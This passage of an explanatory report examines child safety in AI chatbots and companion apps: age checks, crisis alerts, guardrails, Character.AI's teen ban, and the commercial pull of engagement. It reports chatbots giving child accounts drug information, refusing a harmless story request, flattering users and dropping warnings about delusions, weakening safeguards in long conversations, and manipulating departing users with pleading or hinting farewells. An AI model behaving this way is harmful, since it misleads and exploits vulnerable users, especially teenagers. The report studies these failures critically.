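Crisis alerts are more reliable in a specialised product because far more of its users are in crisis. The institute reports that AI mental health apps made for teenagers arranged a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. If one in ten users of such an app were in crisis, the same detector would find 95,000 of the 100,000 crises in a million accounts and raise 9,000 false alarms. About 91% of its alerts would be right, so the app could act on a single message. This supports sending distressed teenagers to services built for them, whatever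 a general chatbot's maker does about its alerts.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

The institute also tested OpenAI's age prediction. It opened several accounts for fictional 19-year-olds, and its testers then wrote as if they were much younger. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission, and in some they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode.

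OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks, and gives users some added protection in the meantime. A seven-day test can't refute that. The company has good reason not to act on a single remark, since adults joke, role-play and type for their children. But OpenAI has also said that it defaults to the teen version when it isn't confident of someone's age, which is hard to reconcile with up to two weeks of weaker protection for a user who says they are 13. The testers also saw no sign of the interim protections. A parent who sees a reply written for a 13-year-old could reasonably assume that teen mode is on.

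### Gemini for children and teenagers

Google had earlier taken a similar approach with its chatbot, Gemini, which has one version for children under 13 and another for teenagers. In September 2025, Common Sense Media announced a "high risk" rating for both in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini Under 13*, the children's version appears to be the adult one with extra safety features, "not something built from the ground up for kids". The testers inferred this from how Gemini behaved, since they couldn't see how Google had made it.

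Some of the behaviour is good evidence for the inference. A five-year-old and a twelve-year-old got the same replies, and the replies' average reading level was between tenth and eleventh grade. The filters were also inconsistent. Gemini refused to write a story about a monster chasing a girl, but it told child accounts how to obtain illegal drugs.

To protect children's privacy, Gemini kept little memory of what they had said, sometimes even within a single chat. As a result, it could give a user dangerous information without taking into account their earlier remarks about wanting to hurt themselves. Limiting memory makes a chatbot less like a friend, but it also gives the other safeguards less information to use.

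Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) found that the teenagers' version of Gemini firmly refused romantic roleplay and said clearly that it was a computer. It responded well to short, obvious statements of distress, but it missed signs of mania and psychosis that emerged gradually, and sometimes praised them. In one conversation, Gemini recognised a possible delusion and urged the tester to seek help. When the tester replied that nothing was wrong, Gemini apologised and dropped the subject. A filter for harmful content would have found nothing to block in that exchange, because the failure was ordinary sycophancy.

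Later ratings of Google's products are no better. In January, Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026) rated the version for schools "high risk", reporting many of the same problems. It praised the privacy protections but noted that schools couldn't turn off mental health support. In July, Common Sense Media (2026) gave the AI answers in Google Search its worst rating, "unacceptable", partly because parents and schools can't turn those answers off. Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google switched Gemini on by default for many school accounts in August.

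Google rejected the July findings. McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, quotes its objection that the report tested "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike real use. Google also pointed out that parents can turn off Search altogether, and told Axios that it couldn't reproduce the results. Its failure to reproduce them is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI search can give different answers to the same query. A failure that occurs one time in twenty is hard to reproduce but will still reach many children. Google's complaint about contrived queries is fairer, because measuring how common these failures are would require usage data, which Google has and the testers don't.

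### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages over a long time, give an answer that breaks its rules.

Outside testers found the same weakness in other companies' products. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) reported tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, done with a Stanford laboratory. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to a passage quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests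 took place before it had introduced important updates for teenagers, a reply companies can nearly always give because they change their products faster than anyone can test them.

Part of the explanation is probably that a language model produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far. The developer's instructions make up much of that text at the start, but a hundred messages later most of it is the exchange between the user and the chatbot, and the model tends to continue the pattern. If it has agreed with someone for an hour, it will most likely agree again. Training may also prepare the model poorly for long conversations, if most of the examples it learned from were short.

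Long conversations would be riskier even if a chatbot's safeguards never weakened. Suppose that a constant 1% of its replies to a distressed user are seriously wrong. Over ten replies, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Over 150 replies, it is about 78%. To find out whether its safeguards are weakening, a company therefore has to compare the error rate late in a conversation with the rate at the start. Counting how many long conversations go wrong would mix any weakening with the effect of length.

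The right remedy depends on whether safeguards weaken during a conversation or fail at a constant rate. If they weaken, starting a new conversation should help. The school version of Gemini ends conversations it flags as unsafe and makes the student open a new one. Common Sense Media considers this feature helpful, though it is unlikely to feel that way to a student who has just confided something. If the error rate is constant, a new conversation changes nothing, and the company needs to reduce either the errors per reply or the time users spend talking. Tuning a product to lengthen conversations makes the problem worse in either case.

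### A second model as supervisor

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built SHIELD, a guardrail for relational harms that ordinary filters tend to miss. SHIELD is a second language model instructed to check each message and the chatbot's reply for five behaviors: encouraging over-attachment, violating boundaries, taking part in abusive roleplay, manipulating users into staying, and discouraging their other relationships. If it finds one, it issues a warning.

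The researchers used language models to help write 100 test prompts, including ten harmless technical questions as controls, and gave them to five chatbots. A researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged the 498 usable replies and found 64 (12.9%) concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64, which left 5.2% of all replies both concerning and unflagged. The relative reduction in unflagged concerning replies ranged from 50% for GPT-4.1 to 79% for a small Google model. SHIELD also wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable replies it checked.

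The researchers tested Llama Guard 4, a standard guard model from Meta, in SHIELD's place, and it flagged none of the 64 replies. A company that relied on Llama Guard 4 alone could have reported a working safety filter while missing every one of these harms. SHIELD missed four in ten concerning replies, but it is still worth adding as an extra layer because it catches harms that an ordinary filter misses.

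In the reported reduction, a reply counts as dealt with once SHIELD has flagged it. No users took part, so nobody knows whether a warning would make a lonely person less attached or just annoyed. Each test also covered only a single message and reply, while this kind of harm usually builds up over weeks.

In ordinary use, a larger share of SHIELD's warnings would be false alarms, for the same reason as with the alerts to parents. About 63% of its warnings in the study were right, but the researchers designed many of the prompts to provoke bad replies. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies were concerning, 10,000 replies would contain 100 bad ones. SHIELD would catch about 59 of them and wrongly flag about 505 other replies, so roughly one warning in ten would be right. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned for the task could do better. They also expect many AI companion companies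 to resist such a system because their businesses depend on high engagement.

### Harms that reach the news

Testers can find only the harms they think to look for. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* instead examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest from two smaller databases. Two people independently classified each incident by the kind of harm and by the failure most directly responsible, then settled their disagreements.

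The largest group, with 475 incidents, involved harm to children's dignity or identity, and nearly all of these concerned sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm came next, with 409 incidents, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers caution against reading these counts as a ranking of what hurts children most. A fake nude image circulating around a school is more likely to make the news than a child gradually withdrawing from friends.

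| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own errors | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The first group includes 146 incidents that the researchers attribute to over-reliance or to misleadingly humanlike design. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's replies, seldom cover these problems. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app, so an age check or an alert to their parents couldn't have protected them. In another, a school's AI system made a common kind of error, mistaking a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and the school's procedures led to armed police handcuffing the student.

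The classification is only moderately reliable. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement on the main failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. The incidents involve recommendation systems, toys and robots as well as chatbots. The researchers didn't record whether the models had passed any benchmarks, so the claim in the study's title is their argument rather than something they measured.

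The small share of model errors in the incident databases may mean, as the researchers believe, that makers and regulators concentrate too much on what a model says and too little on where and how people use it. But the share would also be small if filters and trained refusals were working well, since nobody reports an incident when a filter blocks a dangerous reply.

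## Whether changed designs have made products safer

Nobody reports an incident when a filter blocks a dangerous reply or when a company has already removed the feature that would have caused one. Finding out whether a design change helped therefore requires measuring how users were doing before and after it, ideally alongside similar people whose product stayed the same. Companies have changed many designs in the name of safety but have seldom published such a comparison.

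### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers

In December 2024, after several lawsuits, Character.AI added guardrails. It gave users under 18 a separate model, filtered their messages and its characters' replies, and began notifying people who had been chatting for an hour. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). It would also introduce a new system for checking ages.

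The company's explanation was close to the argument for safety by design. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes its concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the conversation itself is the hazard, a better filter won't remove it. But Futurism noted that the announcement cited no internal safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had measured the problem it was trying to fix.

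Character.ai offered teenagers Stories instead, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual tales in which the user chooses how the plot develops. A story with a plot gives a lonely teenager fewer openings to confide than an empty text box does. But Stories was still meant to keep teenagers on the site, so engagement remained a goal.

Only part of this was a design change by the switch-off test. Stories leaves out the open-ended relationship, but the adult chatbot stayed in the same app, behind an age check. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, calls the company's enforcement of age limits weak and mentions anecdotal reports that young people still get in. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but within a day of the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit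 Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks.

Nobody has published data on how many of the roughly two million affected users stopped talking to chatbots, entered a false birthday, or moved to another app, or on whether any of them felt better or worse afterward.

Character.AI's ban could have reduced harm to teenagers or increased it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers would have come to harm if the company had changed nothing. After the ban, half of its teenage users give up companion chatbots, 20% stay by lying about their age, and 30% move to another app. If the other app is just as risky, about 50 teenagers come to harm. If it is twice as risky, 80 do, and if it is three times as risky, 110 do, which is more than without the ban. The result would be worse if the most attached teenagers were the most likely to move.

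Some users do look for alternatives. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, has a category for posts about joining the platform or leaving it for others, including posts about tools users have built to help each other move. Those posts aren't limited to teenagers, so they can't provide the missing numbers.

A careful follow-up now looks unlikely because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), will wind the platform down if it finds no suitable buyer. The bankruptcy isn't good evidence about the ban either, since *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

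The bankruptcy also exposed a hazard that the redesign had left in place. Character.AI had stopped teenagers from chatting but kept records of their earlier chats. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company planned to auction these records on 1 December, and that a $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reported that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Kletz's slogan about leaks fits stored conversations better than almost anything else in a chatbot, because a company can delete them.

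### Losing a companion

Character.AI's ban risked causing the same kind of distress as OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some teenagers might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost their characters, and had asked the state to warn the public.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this kind of distress on Reddit. It lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship, including Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. Half of the changes concerned safety or compliance, a category that also covers copyright claims and app stores' rules.

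For 19 of these events, the researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from the apps' Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They measured how much of each day's writing expressed grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. They used the 90 days before each change to estimate what would have happened without it, and communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for outside events.

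Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after a change. On several measures, they rose more when the change removed or severely restricted something the relationship depended on, and when the company gave users little help with the transition. So the changes that remove most of a relational hazard may also hurt existing users most at first.

The study probably overstates how distressing a typical change is. The researchers included a change only if users had lost access to their companion completely or there was already evidence that they had reacted badly. A change also brings upset people to Reddit, so a community's posts can become sadder even if its members on average don't. Two weeks is also far too short to detect benefits such as better sleep or renewed friendships, though it is long enough to detect distress.

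Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI's four weeks of notice and falling time limits therefore seem sensible, whatever the merits of the ban.

Some of the Reddit users that Namvarpour and colleagues studied supported sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but thought a total ban went too far because it also took away comfort and creative writing. One said that many teenagers used the apps to get through hard moments.

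A ban that covers several companies at once leaves users with fewer alternatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that a Chinese rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps in July, and that users were grieving. Researchers could learn much more about life without a companion app by following those users for a year than by studying Character.AI's ban, which left most rival apps available.

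### Trials that varied the chatbot

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known one, in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They assigned each participant to one of three versions (text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

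The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. The differences between designs were small, usually a fraction of a point on scales that went up to four or five. People using a voice version at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

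Among heavy users, those assigned to impersonal topics tended to be more dependent on the chatbot. Limiting a chatbot to tasks such as homework and recipes, as supporters of safety by design often recommend, may therefore do less to prevent dependence than it appears to.

Time spent predicted outcomes more consistently than voice or topic did. In every version, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign people to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it. The average participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, so the trial had few people comparable to a teenager who spends hours on a companion app every night. To separate cause from effect, a trial would have to impose a time limit on some users and not others.

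Another trial varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, the trait that most worries critics of companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered this trait by degrees by adjusting the model's internal activity, a method that leaves the rest of the model much the same. The experiments included 3,532 people, some of whom took part for four weeks.

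People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first. Over the month they enjoyed them less, but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of extensive use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. This is the best evidence so far that a maker can increase attachment by design without making users better off.

Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most enjoyment and the most attachment, perhaps because the extreme ones were off-putting. If that holds for commercial products, a company that tones down a jealous character like xAI's Ani to an affectionate one could make users more attached. A company that wants less attachment may have to reduce relationship-seeking to well below the moderate level, and should measure the result.

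Both trials recruited adults. A comparable trial with lonely fourteen-year-olds would be hard to justify ethically, at least with the versions researchers expect to be harmful. Trials could instead start from a product teenagers already use and randomly give some of them a version that does less to keep them engaged.

### Changing what a feed rewards

Facebook has a longer record than any chatbot maker of changing the kind of engagement its product is designed to increase, and much of what is known about the results comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score based largely on how likely people were to comment on, react to or share a post. Facebook's researchers warned that the score favoured angry and sensational posts.

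In spring 2020, Facebook removed the part of this score that rewarded posts about politics and health for the reactions they would probably attract as people passed them on. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) reported that early tests of the change had reduced the spread of false posts. Later that year, Facebook stopped counting the angry-face reaction, which had once been worth five times as much as a like. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists.

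Facebook made a broader change after the 2020 election, when it tried to reduce political content in the feed. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics* (2023) describes internal findings that views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of less trusted ones, and that users complained more about misinformation. Removing a reward for a specific bad trait seems to have worked better than suppressing a whole subject, including its good posts.

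Facebook tested its ranking on large groups of users, so the results are fairly strong evidence that a company can change what people see by changing what it rewards. They are weak evidence about wellbeing, because the company measured false posts, violent posts and complaints, and didn't show that people who saw fewer such posts were less anxious or slept better. The results also may not apply to chatbots, since a feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot trained on a new objective writes different replies.

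### Settings that changed under the UK code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of data protection standards for services that children are likely to use, took full effect in September 2021. Around that time Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in many countries, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 child safety and privacy changes by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, including 42 in 2021, the most in any year.

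The timing suggests that the code had some influence, but other laws and bad publicity were also pushing the companies to make similar changes. The count also gives a minor new menu option the same weight as a new default, though defaults matter much more. Instagram said that in its tests eight in ten young people kept the private setting when it was the default.

None of this shows that children became happier or safer. There are no good data linking the code to outcomes such as children's sleep, their mood or how often strangers approach them. Such an effect would be hard to find in national statistics, because companies made many of the changes in several countries at once, leaving no obvious comparison group for British children.

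Companies could already estimate the effect of a default setting more reliably, as could researchers with access to their data. If the default applies only to under-16s, users who joined shortly before their sixteenth birthday should be much like those who joined shortly after it, apart from the setting. Comparing how many unwanted messages the two groups receive would therefore give a reasonable estimate of the setting's effect.

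### Leaving material out of the training data

Some makers of image generators have removed sexual or violent pictures from the training data. When OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, the filter for sexual images removed proportionally more pictures of women than of men, so the resulting model generated women less often. OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to some of the remaining images.

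Filtering of this kind changes what a model can easily generate. No one knows whether it has reduced the amount of abusive imagery in the world, because people can keep using older models released without the same precautions, or train an open model further on material its makers left out. Reports of AI-made abuse images have increased since 2022, but that doesn't show that filtered models are no safer, since the people making those images have little reason to use a filtered model.

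With language models, researchers can compare building in safety during pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text, with adding it later. Maini and colleagues did this with small models in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web text for harm and rewrote much of the harmful material to explain the danger. They also added examples of refusals and marked harmful passages so that the model could learn to recognise them and avoid producing similar text. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with the ordinary model and 8.4% with the safety-pretrained one, which did just as well on general tasks. Removing harmful text alone was not enough, and much of the benefit came from teaching the model why such text was harmful.

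O'Brien and colleagues (2025) came closer to passing the switch-off test in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the subject, far more than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a chatbot that can search the web would need a guardrail as well.

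Biological weapons are unusually easy to leave out of training data because most people never need to read about them. For jealousy or flattery, changing a model's tendencies is more realistic than removing its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) supplemented a model's pretraining data with many documents in which AI systems behave well. The model's rate of misaligned choices on their tests fell from 45% to 9%, and later training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

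Training after pretraining can also carry over to new situations, depending on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic ran on older versions of its chatbot, Claude. Training a model on cases much like those in a safety test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas that looked quite different from the training. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

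If the same holds for companion chatbots, training one on a thousand examples of saying goodnight politely may teach it little beyond that behavior. Teaching it why a user's friendships and sleep matter might work better. But nobody has compared how the two approaches affect emotional dependence. The tests in these pretraining studies concern dangerous requests and an AI's own misconduct, and none measured whether a person became attached to the model over several weeks.

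### Measures that nobody has tested for long enough

Saha and colleagues found the same gap in their review of 100 studies. None of the studies proposed changing how a model is trained to behave, and the researchers worked around the existing model instead. According to the review, the people who study children and the people who shape the model are separate groups.

The review matched each risk with the measures meant to reduce it, which produced 80 pairs. Researchers had evaluated the measure in 14 of these pairs (18%) and only proposed it in 40. The review covers English-language papers, mostly from conferences on how people use computers, so it may have missed clinical trials and companies' own tests.

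Several proposals for companion chatbots are design changes, such as giving characters less personal backstory, building natural stopping points into conversations, and encouraging users to get back in touch with people they know. No study in the review ran long enough to show whether any of these changes reduces attachment or dependence. None tested a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it, which matters because children are good at finding ways around rules.

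Researchers tested one of these design changes, step-by-step guidance of the kind that OpenAI's Study Mode gives, in a study of writing lessons. It made weaker students rely on the AI more, because they had too little class time to work through all the feedback. The researchers recommended adjusting the help to each student's ability and the length of the lesson.

Saha and colleagues also warn that abrupt restrictions on companions may push users to other systems, and that removing a companion doesn't address the loneliness that led a teenager to it. Attachment can outlast use of the app, so a company that counts deleted accounts as successes would miss it. One teenager who had deleted Character.AI still thought about the characters every day and felt guilty for abandoning them.

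Even a company that wanted to measure the right thing would have trouble telling imaginative play from dependence. Two teenagers may each spend three hours with the same character, one to write a fantasy saga and the other to escape an unbearable time at school. Their usage data could look identical, and a single conversation can begin as play and turn into something else. A time limit would interrupt both, though only one might need it. To find out which, someone would have to ask about sleep, schoolwork and friends, which don't appear in a chat log unless the teenager mentions them.

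## Whether safer design costs a company its users

A company that finds a way to make its chatbot less habit-forming still has to decide whether to use it. If safer versions keep their customers, the company has a commercial reason to build them and needs little outside pressure. If they lose customers, it has a reason to weaken any protection that works, whether a filter or a design change. The effect on customers may differ between protections. A general assistant that refuses to flirt with thirteen-year-olds will probably lose very few customers, while a companion app that ends lonely subscribers' nightly three-hour chats could lose many.

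### What OpenAI counted

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at a company used to judging its work by whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

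The conflict grew after OpenAI fixed part of the problem. GPT-5, released that August, validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusions. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That autumn OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality, after Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues.

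This is good evidence of commercial pressure on a company that had just made its product safer. It is weaker evidence that the safety changes drove users away, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Users may have missed GPT-4o's warm tone but not its encouragement of delusions.

### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps have a more direct way to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users of three chatbots said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that someone is about to leave.

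The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a message like "It's time for me to head out." They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed advertisements | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | yes | yes |
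| Talkie | 57% | yes | yes |
| Replika | 31% | no | yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | no | yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | yes | yes |
| Flourish | 0% | no | no |

The average rate of clingy farewells across the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can say goodbye without pleading. The audit can't show that anyone at the other companies told their chatbots to plead, since a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might do so without instruction. Chai, which has openly described training its chatbots to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five, so clingy farewells are a poor guide to how hard a company is pursuing engagement.

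The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and gave each person one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
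|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment didn't explain why. The reply that used a hint worked by making people curious. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative one, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

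People resented being grabbed or begged to stay, so an app that does this may eventually lose users. The hint kept them in the app about six times as long as a plain farewell and didn't measurably increase their intention to quit. Competition might therefore eliminate the crudest tactics but leave the most effective one. De Freitas similarly says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that users may abandon an app only if they detect the manipulation.

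But staying an extra minute and a half doesn't show that a user will renew a subscription. The participants were paid volunteers who had not used the chatbot before, and those who rated their intention to quit had read only one exchange. A company could test this on a real app by comparing retention between users who got a hint and users who got a plain farewell, but none has published such a test.

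### How much agreement people want

Experiments on personal advice suggest that people prefer chatbots that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In two experiments, including the one with live chats, sycophantic replies made participants about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. The sycophantic replies also made participants more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

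Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When they could choose which to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

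The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those assigned the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. A company that measured only chat ratings would have judged the sycophantic chatbot a success.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no evidence that people preferred a more sycophantic chatbot. They had 1,510 Americans make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, some after a short chat with an ordinary chatbot and some after a chat with a more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could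 be due to chance. The researchers then tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues' alternative told people they were wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues removed the validating language from theirs. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the points it raised favouring what the user was leaning towards. People also probably want more sympathy about a quarrel with a sister than about a savings account. Most likely, users like roughly the amount of agreement they now get. If so, a company gains little by adding flattery but may lose something by adopting a safer design, which would require removing it.

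The measured loss also depends on what users are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people asked for their immediate preference, which is what a thumbs-up button collects, favoured a model's original replies over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not by a clear majority.

### The protests over GPT-4o

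OpenAI partly reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to *Friend or Tool?* (2025) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

Many of the protesters had other complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment or companionship in 27% of them. Other users had built their work around the model and lost it without notice, or argued that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a later and much larger collection of posts and found that about 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Longer notice would have answered some of these complaints without making the model less safe.

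The protests are also weak evidence of how many customers OpenAI stood to lose. By early 2026, only a tiny share of users still chose GPT-4o, although at ChatGPT's size that was hundreds of thousands of people. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to a billion in 2026. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 without knowing which was which, they rated GPT-5.2 more useful and more enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again.

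This is the closest thing to a real case of a safer version keeping its users, but they may also have stayed because the newer models were more capable and OpenAI had made ChatGPT friendlier in the meantime. A three-minute conversation about investments also can't reproduce what someone loses after a year of confiding in the same model. A change that barely affects the company can still badly hurt a small group of very attached users.

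### The claim that safety pays

Some people in the industry say safety and growth do not conflict. *Building Safety-by-Design into Consumer AI*, published by k-ID, summarises a 2026 discussion in which k-ID's head of product and a safety manager at Character.AI argued that good age-adapted design increases the potential market, engagement and the value of each customer. Both companies had an interest in saying so, since k-ID sells technology for adapting products to a user's age and Character.AI runs a consumer AI product. The summary gives no figures.

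The claim that safer design need not cost a company its users is plausible for some products. A school won't buy a homework tutor that flirts with students, and parents may pay for one they trust. The claim is much less plausible for a companion app whose heaviest users are also its most dependent.

Failures are expensive too. By November 2025, OpenAI had faced five wrongful-death lawsuits and a great deal of bad publicity. But a company may still make more money by taking the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature earns $20 million a year and carries a 5% yearly chance of a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the feature is still profitable. If the potential loss is $500 million, the expected loss rises to $25 million a year, which is more than the feature earns. Even then, the team that owns the feature sees the income every week and may have moved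 on before anyone sues.

### Subscriptions, advertisements and purchases

How much a company loses from a safer design depends on how it charges. A simple estimate of what a user is worth is

value = revenue per month × average number of months the user stays.

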